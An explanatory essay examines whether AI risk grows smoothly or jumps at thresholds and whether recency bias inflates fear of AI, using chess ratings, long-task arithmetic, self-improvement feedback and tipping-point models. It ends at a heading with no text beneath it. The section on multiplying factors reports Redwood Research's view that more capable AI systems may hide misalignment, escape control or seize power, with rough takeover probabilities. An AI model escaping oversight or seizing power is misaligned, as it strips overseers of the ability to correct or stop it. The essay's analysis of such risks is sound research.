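# Whether technological risk grows smoothly or jumps at thresholds, and whether recency bias inflates public fear of AI

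## The two questions and how they connect

Most arguments about the danger of artificial intelligence (AI) involve two disputes. The first is whether a technology's danger rises in step with its power, or stays low up to some level of power and then jumps. The second is whether people who worry about AI overrate its worst outcomes because whatever is new feels unprecedented, or whether the most capable AI really does differ from earlier technologies in its scale and autonomy. Autonomy is a system's ability to choose and carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one.

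Both disputes were in the news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, then put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade at more than 10 percent, and that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this was "not unreasonable". Nine days after that interview, the political scientist John Mueller replied in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) that "such extravagant concerns are hardly new".

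### Risk, and two ways it can grow

Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, over a stated period. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a house fire is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per year or per lifetime, and whether the fire would scorch a kitchen or kill a family. Capability is what a technology can do, measured on some scale, such as a train's top speed, an AI model's test scores, or the length of the tasks the model can finish. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so the systems it refers to change from year to year.

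Risk grows smoothly when a small increase in capability always brings a small increase in risk. In driving, for example, each extra kilometre per hour lengthens the stopping distance a little and makes a crash a little worse. The energy of a crash rises with the square of the speed, so each extra kilometre per hour adds more energy than the last, but driving doesn't turn from safe to deadly at any particular speed.

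In a threshold effect, a small increase in capability near some level brings a large increase in risk or ability. For example, a ten-centimetre rise in a river floods a town if the water is already at the top of the levee, but not if it is well below the top.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* uses nuclear fission, the standard physical example, to define a threshold. (It is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) In a lump of uranium, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor is the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the one before. With a factor of 0.99, a million neutrons fall to about 43 after a thousand generations; with a factor of 1.01, they grow to about 21 billion. Adding a little uranium is enough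 to raise the factor from 0.99 to 1.01, even though the atoms are the same and split in the same way.

In that example, the neutron count after any fixed number of generations rises continuously with the factor, without a jump, though the rise is very steep near one. So whether a change counts as sudden depends partly on the size of the steps people take. An experimenter may see the rise coming when adding uranium by the gram but miss it when adding it by the kilogram. AI developers have sometimes taken large steps. OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion.

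A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a company or regulator has decided in advance to require stronger safeguards. It doesn't have to coincide with a threshold effect, just as a speed limit of 50 doesn't mean that driving suddenly becomes more dangerous at 51.

### Three curves

Someone who calls AI progress smooth, or sudden, could be talking about any of three curves.

The most familiar graph plots capability against time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task AI can complete, and that length has grown roughly exponentially for several years. Exponential growth is fast, but it isn't a jump. The Yudkowsky and Soares supplement gives the example of bacteria that double every hour in a dish. For a day or two nobody can see them, and a few hours later they cover everything. If the dish is full at hour 48, it was half full at hour 47 and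 about a tenth of one percent full at hour 38. But the bacteria doubled every hour throughout, so anyone counting them could have predicted when the dish would fill. A discontinuity is a jump well above what was expected from the past trend, such as a dish that goes from one percent to full in a single hour.

Drawing this curve requires a scale, and the psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that one exists. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes and disputes Pinker's objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through humans to superintelligence. Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others. Alexander responds with a finding by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variance in AI models' benchmark scores, and with the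 Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarizes a model's abilities in one number. This is decent evidence that one number captures most of what the tests measure, but weaker evidence about any particular dangerous skill, which could fall in the remaining 20 percent or outside the tests altogether.

Ability at a dangerous task, such as breaking into a guarded computer network or talking an amateur through making a pathogen, therefore needs its own curve, plotted against general capability. That ability can jump suddenly even when general capability rises smoothly. DeepMind's program AlphaGo shocked people when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Researchers could afterwards plot the gradual improvement of Go programs, but the result of a match against one of the best humans had flipped from loss to win.

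Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement gives a broader example. A human brain looks much like a chimpanzee's, only three or four times larger, and it evolved in small steps, but only humans have been to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if small changes led to such a jump in ability in humans, the same can probably happen with AI. This is one case, and nobody knows which change in the brain was responsible, as they concede. They also concede that whatever language or science did for humans may have no counterpart in AI, which had some of both from the start.

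The remaining curve plots risk against that dangerous ability. Its shape depends a good deal on factors outside the AI system, namely who wants to do harm, what defences they face, and how quickly anyone responds. William Broad and Cade Metz (2026), in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, mention that a single gallon of anthrax, suitably distributed, could end human life. That has not happened, presumably in large part because distributing it that way is difficult and few people would want to try.

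Any of these curves can be smooth while another jumps. General capability might climb steadily while hacking skill jumps because a model can now do the last missing step in an attack. Risk might still barely change if defenders use the same model to fix the vulnerabilities first. Or hacking skill might improve gradually while risk jumps when attackers get past the one defence that had been stopping all of them. A smooth trend on METR's graph is compatible with either case.

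### The recency-bias argument

Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, gave a short version of the case against worrying at the DealBook Summit in December 2024, on a panel released as a podcast, The New York Times' *The A.I. Revolution* (2024). Such fears are typical in the history of technology, Guo said; at some point "everything from trains to electricity was considered the end of the world". Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

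1. Recent developments always feel unprecedented to the people living through them.
2. People therefore give too much weight to the worst futures of new technologies.
3. AI is a new technology.
4. So fear of AI is inflated.

Freddie deBoer makes the strongest case for the opening premise in his essay *The Temporal Copernican Principle*. Copernicus taught astronomers not to assume that the Earth sits in a special place, and deBoer wants commentators to stop assuming that they live at a special time. Human psychology pushes everyone towards that assumption, so in his view a claim that AI will remake civilisation needs extraordinary evidence.

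"Always" is too strong, though, and Guo's own examples are shaky. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds no popular apocalyptic fear of trains or electric light. People did have lesser worries about railways and electricity. The paper dates the first technological apocalypse with a mass following to the years after the First World War, when people feared ever more powerful weapons. The argument doesn't need the train example, because Mueller's example of a British prime minister who declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation supports it better.

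The argument depends more on the inference from novelty to fear, and the word "therefore" leaves out part of it. Recency bias, strictly, is giving recent observations more weight than earlier ones that are equally good evidence. A person with this bias will overrate a danger just after a disaster and underrate it after a quiet decade, so the bias alone doesn't explain why something new would seem too frightening. That requires a further mechanism, and there are at least two possible ones.

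One explanation for fear of AI is that it is unfamiliar. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz. He added that AI generates huge concern because it is poorly understood and feels out of people's control. The economist Robin Hanson proposes another explanation in *Modern Worries*. A good outcome often needs many things to go right, while a bad one may need only one thing to go wrong. So the more technologies and processes people know about, the more disasters they can imagine by combining them, and fear of AI is close to the most extreme case. This differs from recency bias because it would affect even someone who remembered history perfectly, though it leads to the same conclusion. Investment in AI is some evidence against Hanson's explanation, since he grants that it reveals great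 hopes, and many people can therefore evidently imagine AI going well.

Suppose, all the same, that people do fear every new technology, harmless or not. The conclusion still doesn't follow. What follows is that their fear carries no information. In the terms of probability theory, the odds that a technology is dangerous, once one learns that people fear it, are

odds beforehand × (chance of fear if it is dangerous ÷ chance of fear if it is harmless).

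If people are equally afraid either way, the fraction is one and the odds don't change. Similarly, a fire alarm that never stops ringing isn't evidence for or against a fire. The argument can show that public fear isn't evidence of danger, but showing that the fear is too high also requires knowing the prior odds.

### Inflated against what?

In Hammitt's illustration, accident statistics show that people are wrong to see airlines as more dangerous than cars. No such count exists for human extinction by AI, and informed people disagree wildly. According to *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), an essay by a sceptic of such scenarios, Alexander has put the probability at between one in five and one in three, without giving dates. Hubinger's figure is more than 10 percent within a single decade. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial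 Intelligence, says "We are very far away" and would worry about an escaped virus long before an escaped AI. A member of the public who put the risk at 10 percent would look alarmist next to Etzioni and complacent next to Alexander. Prospect rejects the whole exercise, objecting to the framing and to how readily journalists defer to people inside the industry.

DeBoer tries to get around the disagreement by deriving a benchmark from arithmetic alone. He assumes humans have existed for 300,000 years. One long lifetime is a tiny part of that, so the chance that it overlaps with the most important period should be tiny too. He puts the chance at 0.33 percent, but Alexander points out in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that the correct figure is 0.033 percent.

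Alexander's main objection is to measuring everything in calendar years. Years are the right unit for asteroid strikes, which don't depend on human activity. To estimate the chance that the greatest playwright in history is alive today, one should count people, and about 7 percent of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. For inventions, one should count technological and economic progress, which is concentrated in recent times. About 20 percent of it, measured by the logarithm of world output, has happened within deBoer's lifetime. Alexander estimates a roughly 15 percent chance that the most exciting advance so far falls within that lifetime, and about a 30 percent chance that a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution does. Measuring by progress instead of years changes the answer by a factor of several hundred.

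These numbers are rough, as Alexander acknowledges, and one comes from eyeballing a paper on productivity. They also mostly concern importance rather than catastrophe. Alexander puts the chance of an apocalypse within one's lifetime at "maybe 7%" but is unsure how to calculate it. The stronger point is that observation quickly overrides starting odds of this kind. The chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05 percent, but someone who sees the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number at once. If so, settling whether fear of AI is inflated requires evidence about AI, which neither deBoer's fraction nor Alexander's provides.

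### What a safe record is worth

People have used increasingly capable AI for years, and it has not ended the world. How much this should reassure people depends on whether the risk grows smoothly or jumps at thresholds, so the first question bears on whether public fear of AI is inflated.

If risk grows smoothly, the next model is a little more dangerous than the last, and a long safe run with earlier models is evidence about its safety, the strength of which can be calculated. If risk jumps at a threshold, a safe run below the threshold is poor evidence about the risk above it. For example, fifty dry years behind a levee show that a town stays dry while the river is below the top of the levee, but not what happens when the river rises over it.

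Guo's argument therefore depends on an unstated assumption about how risk grows. Guo uses trains and electricity as a reference class, the set of past cases with which a new case is compared. Their history is a guide to AI only if AI's risk grows the way theirs did, as people who regard AI as a normal technology think it does. If there is a threshold ahead with no counterpart in the history of railways, the feeling that AI is unprecedented might be correct even if it comes from bias.

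The threshold view has its own difficulty, which is that nobody knows where the thresholds are or how close AI is to them. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* acknowledges this and concludes that people must act before things get visibly out of hand. It compares waiting to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when they are halfway to the moon. But if the past record can't show that AI is safe, it also can't show that a threshold is near. Claims that one is near need some evidence, because a threshold nobody can locate may lie just past the next model or far beyond anything engineers will ever build.

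The answer to the first question doesn't necessarily settle the second. If risk jumps at a threshold that AI never reaches, today's fear would still be inflated. Smooth growth can also lead to catastrophe, and Yudkowsky and Soares write in their supplement that their forecast of human extinction doesn't depend on thresholds, which matter to them mainly for how soon people have to act. Smooth growth doesn't guarantee much warning either, since bacteria that double every hour cover only about a thousandth of their dish ten hours before they fill it.

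## Mathematical models of smooth and sudden risk

A gradual rise in capability can bring a sudden rise in danger in several ways, most of which have a simple mathematical model. Numerical examples are useful because "sudden" can mean anything from a change spread over fifteen years to one that happens between two neighbouring values of a parameter.

### Contests

When an AI system competes with people, a modest edge in skill can become a large edge in results. Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

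1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Equal players expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, has used chess to argue that steady progress can have sudden effects. Chess engines gained about 50 Elo points a year for forty years. According to Jones, a grandmaster who could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90 percent ten years later. People who worry about AI argue that it may become able to outwit humans just as suddenly.

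By the formula, however, an engine gaining 50 points a year would take about 15 years, not ten, to raise its expected score from 10 percent to 90 percent. It would have to gain 763 points, going from a deficit of about 382 to a lead of about 382. Its expected score would be 32 percent after five years, 66 percent after ten and 89 percent after fifteen. The score would never rise by more than about seven percentage points a year, which is quick but leaves plenty of time to notice.

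A jump may explain part of the difference. AI Impacts, a research group that looks for discontinuities in technological progress, found that the rating of the best chess program rose fairly regularly between 1984 and 2018, except in 2008, when it jumped by about four years' worth of progress. Adding these four years to the ten raises the engine's score to 86 percent, close to Jones's figure. So if the flip really took a decade, the underlying progress was probably less steady than the story suggests.

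The odds of winning a contest can shift much more sharply than this if it has many rounds. Suppose two sides play 101 games without draws, and whoever wins more games takes everything. Raising one side's chance of winning each game from 40 to 60 percent raises its chance of winning the match from about 2 to about 98 percent. That is a gain of only 141 Elo points, or less than three years of progress at 50 points a year. Nobody knows whether a struggle between people and AI would be more like one game or a hundred, and real rounds are rarely independent, since whoever loses an early one tends to start the next one weaker.

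### Long tasks

Many harmful projects consist of a long series of steps, and a mistake at any step may end the attempt. If a system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes all n steps with probability p^n. For a task of 100 steps, small differences in p matter enormously:

| Success at each step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Task length completed half the time |
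|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 steps |

Raising the success rate on single steps from 95 to 99 percent looks like a small improvement, but it raises the chance of completing the 100-step task from less than 1 percent to more than a third. The same arithmetic is one possible explanation for emergent abilities, which small AI models lack and larger ones appear to gain abruptly.

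The last column of the table comes from a formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025). If a system gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it completes with probability s has about ln(s) ÷ ln(p) steps. Task length can therefore keep doubling while the gains in per-step accuracy shrink. To complete tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps half the time, a system needs per-step accuracies of 50, 71, 84, 92 and 96 percent, respectively.

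The same progress can look slow or explosive depending on the metric. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes this point about METR's measure of task length. The error rate on each step typically falls as a power of the computing used in training. Because computing grows exponentially over time, the error rate falls exponentially, and task length, which is roughly proportional to one divided by the error rate, rises exponentially. A graph of the error rate therefore flattens as it approaches zero, while a graph of task length, which has no upper limit, gets steeper.

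For a long task, success rises from 10 to 90 percent when the error rate falls by a factor of about 22, regardless of the task's length. METR's early estimate, cited by Sinha and colleagues, was that task length doubled every seven months. At that pace, any given long task would go from usually failing to usually succeeding in about two and a half years, which is much faster than the change in chess but still gradual.

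The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant through the task and that the system never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the chance of a flawless run fell below 50 percent within 15 turns even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the models' own errors led to further errors. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, later answers got worse. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reason at length before answering, and in 2025 the best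 of these, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps.

Correcting mistakes, by contrast, can greatly raise the chance of completing a long task. If a system with 95 percent accuracy gets a second try at every step, its chance of failing a step drops from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.6 to 78 percent. This requires that the system can detect its failures and that they have no consequences. An attacker may not get a second try if defenders notice the first failure, so an attack's success may depend as much on whether defenders notice failed attempts as on how good the AI is at each step.

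### Chain reactions

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* calls feedback loops a common cause of threshold effects. The uranium example shows why, and the model works for anything that spreads or builds on itself. If each event causes k further events on average, a single event leads to an expected total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

events, provided k is below 1. The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Above 1 the sum has no limit, and a runaway becomes possible. It isn't certain, because a chain can die out by bad luck in its early stages. Suppose the number of further events follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent rare events, with an average of 1.1. A chain that starts from one event then still dies out about 82 percent of the time.

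Unlike many threshold effects, this one gives warning, because the average chain gets longer as k approaches 1. People who saw it grow from 10 events to 100 would have good reason to stop.

The application that matters most here is AI that helps to build better AI. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a version of k for it:

R = (research gain × share that survives) ÷ hardening.

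The research gain is how much a better AI increases the productivity of AI research. Only a share of that gain carries through testing, training and deployment into the next system. Hardening is how quickly further progress gets more difficult. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones over successive rounds of development, and if R is below 1, its effects fade.

R measures neither how capable AI is nor how fast it is improving. In Burtsev's basic model, more money and more chips speed up progress without changing R, so progress can be rapid even when R is well below 1. R can also pass 1 without anyone noticing. Although 1 is a sharp threshold in the mathematics, the rate of amplification rises smoothly from zero, so the graph of progress has no visible kink.

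Burtsev's simulations show this too. They start in 2026 and place artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, and superintelligence at two arbitrary points on a capability scale. With no feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. With weak feedback, where R never reaches 1, they arrive after about 21 and 74 years, so even a loop that never becomes self-amplifying brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. They arrive after 13 and 25 years when R rises slightly above 1 for a while, and after 4.5 and just under 5 years with the strongest feedback. The dates move gradually as the feedback gets stronger. By the paper's own formula, R starts at 1.5 and 3.75 in the two fastest scenarios, so both assume that AI research has already crossed the threshold. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to cover a range of possibilities,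 not as forecasts.

The best available calculation suggests that R is below 1 today. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition closely related to R > 1. It finds that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability, raised research productivity by about 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Spread over the 16 points the index had risen since early 2025, that gain comes to about 9 percent a point, or roughly 0.6 of what the loop needs. By the formula above, a loop that strong eventually multiplies an initial gain by about 2.5 and then stops.

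Cunningham and colleagues stress that this is a rough estimate, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful for research, and the latest points probably added more than the early ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those would have added about 19 percent, which would put the current value above the threshold even though the average is below it.

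A company that measured only its own loop could also miss the threshold. For example, each improvement at one of two laboratories might lead to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other, through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Each laboratory alone would be below the threshold of 1, but together they would be at 1.1. Burtsev proves the general result, which means that a rule setting a separate limit for each company could fail to keep the combined system below the threshold.

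Above the threshold, growth depends on how long each round of improvement takes. A common model makes the rate of improvement proportional to capability raised to a power r. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is even slightly greater than 1, capability becomes infinite at a finite date, a mathematical "singularity". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real improvement comes in rounds, because someone or something has to design, train and test each new system. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, only finitely many can happen before any given date, so no singularity is possible, however large the gain in each round.

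Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and faster computers then halve the time needed for each subsequent doubling. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years. Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months. After 3.75 years there have been four doublings, and speed then grows sixteenfold each year. Growth that fast would still worry most people, but they could watch it happening. Ord expects any explosive phase to slow when the time per round stops shrinking. In Burtsev's model, R eventually falls back below 1 because research gets harder, at least until a new idea opens up more room for progress.

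### Tipping points

Some systems resist pressure until they suddenly give way. A shallow lake can stay clear for years while fertiliser runs into it, and then turn murky within a season. The textbook equation for this behaviour is

dx/dt = a + x − x³,

where x is the state of the system and a is the pressure on it. When a is 0, the system can rest at x = −1. Raising a to 0.3 moves this resting point only to about −0.79. At a = 0.38 it is at −0.63. But when a passes 0.385, the resting point, by then at about −0.58, disappears altogether, and the system moves all the way to 1.15.

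This is the most abrupt of the models. A tiny increase in a changes where x ends up, even though the equation contains no jump and x always changes continuously over time. Lowering a back to 0.38 does not reverse the change, because the system returns to the lower branch only when a falls below −0.385.

One warning sign is that the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances near the tipping point. The recovery rate falls from 2 per unit of time at a = 0 to only about 0.19 at a = 0.38, so a disturbance lasts about ten times as long. Someone could notice this by disturbing the system slightly from time to time, but would see very little by only watching x. If a rises quickly, there may be no time for such tests.

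In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) tries to apply such models to AI. The variable α is some property of an AI system that fluctuates at random, such as its computing resources or its degree of agency. Below a critical value of α the system is safe, and above it the system jumps to a harmful state. Perrier's theorem is that the probability of an extremely large loss becomes practically the same as the probability of crossing the critical value. If so, regulators could ignore the size of possible disasters and concentrate on keeping α below that value.

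The proof assumes that the harmful state becomes infinitely large just above the critical value, so barely crossing it is as bad as possible. In Perrier's working example, however, the stable state grows gradually from zero. The example uses the potential V = x³ − αx, which can be pictured as a landscape where the system rolls downhill and rests at the low points. The slope, 3x² − α, is zero at x = ±√(α/3), and only the positive solution is stable. The stable state is 0.1 at α = 0.03 and 1 at α = 3. The example also has no safe state below the critical value, because the landscape has no resting point when α is negative.

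If the loss is x², a loss of 100 requires α = 300, far past the critical value of 0. In the paper's own scaling formula, the required distance beyond the threshold also grows with the size of the loss, whereas the theorem requires that distance to shrink to zero. The argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion, which doesn't require catastrophe theory. If all losses require crossing the threshold, the probability of a large loss can't exceed the probability of crossing it.

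The equation dx/dt = a + x − x³ would have been a better example because it does have a jump. But that jump is finite, about 1.73 units high, so the theorem would still fail. No one has fitted either equation to an AI system. Perrier acknowledges that what α stands for is an open question, so it can't yet be measured.

### Factors that multiply

Risk can also rise steeply without a threshold. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons why more capable AI systems pose more risk from misalignment, where a system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. More capable systems are more likely to be badly misaligned without anyone detecting it. Companies will use them more, give them more freedom and check them less. They are also better at escaping control or seizing power if they try. Because these factors increase together, Redwood Research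 expects risk to rise rapidly around the point where AI can replace a large part of human mental work.

The natural way to combine such factors is to multiply them. If each of three factors doubles, the product grows eightfold, and if each doubles again, it reaches 64 times the original. Redwood Research's guesses rise more steeply. Assuming no special effort against misalignment, it puts the risk at the equivalent of a 0.25 percent chance of an AI takeover for AI that makes AI research three times faster, 5 percent for AI that makes it ten times faster, and 25 percent for AI that can fully automate it. The twentyfold increase between the first two estimates need not reflect a sudden jump, because it only requires each of three factors to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

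These are one organisation's guesses, and Redwood Research calls them very uncertain. The shape is easier to defend than the numbers, but multiplying the factors assumes that if any one of them is zero, the whole product is zero. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object to this as a general rule in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. An AI system with no access to the outside world can still do harm if people act on what it tells them, and a single action can have lasting effects even if the system is switched off immediately afterwards. Keeping one factor at zero, say by cutting off internet access, may therefore block one route to disaster while leaving others open.

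Sienicki and Sienicki organise their own analysis around a difference instead of a product:

gap = AI capability − capacity to control AI.

Capacity to control here means the combined ability of developers, institutions and governments to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt what AI systems do. If capability grows faster than control, the gap between them widens, even if both grow smoothly. This picture is appealing because it explains how danger could build up without a leap in AI itself.

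It is also easy to misuse, as they point out: "Neither its value nor its derivative is a catastrophe probability." The gap may widen and still be within a safe margin, or stay constant at a level that was too large from the beginning. A more basic problem is that capability and control have no common scale. Suppose capability goes from 10 to 20 while control goes from 5 to 12. The difference grows from 5 to 8, which suggests that control is falling behind, but the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.7, which suggests that it is catching up. Until somebody shows that units of control can be subtracted from units of capability, both descriptions are equally good, and a chart of the gap reflects only someone's opinion about how to compare the two.

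### What smooths the curve

The models so far mostly concern one system, one task or one threshold. Society contains many of each, and averaging over them can turn many sudden jumps into a smooth rise. Suppose a thousand companies each become vulnerable to AI-assisted hacking at some level of AI capability, with the levels spread evenly from 40 to 80 on a scale of 100. Each company goes from safe to vulnerable instantly, but the number of vulnerable companies rises steadily, by 25 for each point of capability, and the early victims give the others a warning.

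Variation in thresholds makes total risk grow smoothly only if the harms add up. When one success is enough for the whole catastrophe, as it might be with an engineered pathogen, the risk depends on the lowest threshold rather than the average. If 100 independent groups are each willing to cause the catastrophe, and the capability each needs is distributed uniformly at random between 0 and 100, the chance that at least one can succeed is 63 percent when capability reaches 1 and 95 percent when it reaches 3. Having more actors therefore makes the total harm from ordinary crime grow more smoothly, but makes the risk of this kind of catastrophe rise more sharply. The variation in thresholds can also disappear if everyone depends on the same software, since one flaw then exposes all of them at once.

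Risk also grows more smoothly when unfinished attacks cause harm. In the table of 100-step tasks, raising accuracy from 95 to 99 percent increased the chance of complete success about sixtyfold. But if a half-finished attack does half the damage, expected harm depends on the average number of steps completed before the first error. That average is 19 steps at 95 percent accuracy, 63 at 99 percent, and 95 at 99.9 percent. Harm rises in this more gradual way when a thief copies files until he is caught. The steeper increase applies to a plot that achieves nothing until its last step, and defenders have no partial failures to learn from unless they catch such a plot halfway.

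Risk also depends on how fast defences improve. In the chess formula only the difference between the ratings matters, so if attackers and defenders both gain 50 points a year, an attacker's expected score stays the same, however capable both become. If attackers gain 50 and defenders 40, the attacker's expected score still rises from 10 to 90 percent, but it takes 76 years instead of the 15 it would take if defenders didn't improve. A fixed delay in defence raises the risk by a constant amount. Suppose both sides gain 50 points a year and would be equal with the same tools, but defenders always get theirs two years later. Defenders then stay 100 points behind, and an attacker's expected score stays at 64 percent.

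This is probably the strongest reason to expect risk to grow more smoothly than capability at particular tasks, but it isn't a guarantee. Sienicki and Sienicki note that safeguards that start out inadequate can remain so even if they improve as fast as AI does. Defences also have to improve against the relevant kind of attack, since better spam filters, for example, don't protect anyone from pathogens.

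### A sharp danger in an unknown place

A risk that jumps at a threshold can look smooth when nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose it lies somewhere between 0 and 100 on a capability scale, with every position equally likely, and crossing it causes immediate disaster. The probability of having crossed it is 20 percent by level 20 and 21 percent by level 21. Plotted against capability, this probability forms a straight line, just as it might if the danger itself grew steadily. But the line reflects uncertainty about the threshold's position, and the disaster would still happen all at once, with no gradual increase in harm to warn people beforehand.

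Models of smooth and sudden risk differ in how much evidence a safe record provides about future safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats catastrophe as a hazard, the chance per month that it happens given that it hasn't happened yet. Monthly hazards add up, and a total of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H) that a catastrophe occurs. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, a probability of about 11 percent.

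Suppose that people are using AI of a fixed capability, and that they consider a monthly hazard of 0.1 and one of 0.01 equally likely. At the start, the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten months is about 36 percent. After 60 safe months, the higher hazard is very hard to believe, because under it a safe run that long would have had about one chance in 400. The chance of a catastrophe in the next ten months falls to about 10 percent, so people have good reason to be calmer.

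If capability has reached 60 without a disaster, the hidden threshold in the earlier 0-to-100 example must lie in the remaining 40 points. The chance of meeting it in the next 10 points is 10 ÷ 40, or 25 percent, compared with 10 percent for the first 10 points. The safe record therefore raises the estimated risk of the next step.

This result depends partly on the assumption that a threshold exists. If there is instead an even chance that no threshold exists, 60 safe points lower the chance that disaster will ever come from 50 to about 29 percent, but the chance of meeting the threshold in the next 10 points still rises from 5 percent to about 7. The result also depends on the range. If a threshold certainly exists but could be anywhere between 0 and 1,000, the chance of meeting it in the 10 points after 60 is only about 1 percent. The argument that AI must be close to a threshold because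 it hasn't hit one yet therefore depends entirely on where the scale is assumed to end.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes "state hazard", the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, from "step hazard", the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Months of use without incident are evidence mainly about the state hazard. AI companies take both kinds of risk at once, so a record of safe years mixes the two.

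Climate economists have worked on the hidden-threshold problem for longer than AI researchers have. *Tipping points and ambiguity*, by Lemoine and Traeger, explains that in older models the policymaker always knows whether a given policy will tip the system. In their *Watch Your Step* (2014), the policymaker doesn't know where the threshold is, but learns about it by seeing how the climate responds in each period. The possibility of tipping can justify slowing down even when the threshold's location is unknown. In this model, it justifies raising the carbon tax more strongly over time and lowers optimal peak warming by up to half a degree.

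This kind of learning works only if harm appears promptly. *Acting in the Darkness* considers delayed effects and finds that survival provides almost no information when the dangerous activity was low for a long time and rose sharply only recently. In the example with the scale of 100, suppose harm takes a year to appear and capability rose from 40 to 60 during the past year. The absence of harm so far then shows only that the threshold is not in the first 40 points. There is a one in three chance that capability has already passed the threshold, and decisions about the next model cannot change that.

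AI in recent years can fairly be described as growing rapidly with delayed effects. Ordinary malfunctions show up at once, so a record of few incidents is evidence against that kind of harm. It is much weaker evidence against slower harms, such as institutions losing the ability to work without AI, or a flaw that stays hidden until systems have more freedom to act.

### Choosing a model

Each result above depends on assumptions about how the world works, which mathematics alone can't establish. Past data may not establish them either, because different models often fit the same data. Suppose that no AI system has ever completed some catastrophic 100-step attack. Four explanations would fit that record. Per-step accuracy may have risen from 90 to 95 percent, which would have raised the chance of success only from 0.003 to 0.6 percent. Capability may be at level 60, below a hidden threshold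 at 70. There may be a small, steady hazard that hasn't yet caused an attack to succeed, or the danger may not exist. If accuracy then rose to 99 percent, the chance of success would reach 37 percent under the first explanation, but there would still be no danger under the last.

Several of these models could apply to the same AI system, so a single analogy to chess, uranium or a lake can't settle how its risk grows. The Elo model could apply when the system competes with network defenders, the p^n model when it plans a long attack, and the chain-reaction model when it helps to design its successor. Researchers would have to check each one separately. They would measure error rates and retries for the p^n model, and the return on AI-assisted research for the chain-reaction model. Nobody has yet proposed what to measure for the tipping-point equation.

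## Measurements of AI models: do abilities arrive suddenly?

Language models, the AI systems that write text, are well suited to testing whether ability jumps, because developers train the same design at many sizes. A model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power, and researchers have followed that curve across a more than ten-million-fold range. They disagree about whether the abilities people care about, such as adding numbers or passing exams, improve as smoothly as loss.

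### All-or-nothing scoring

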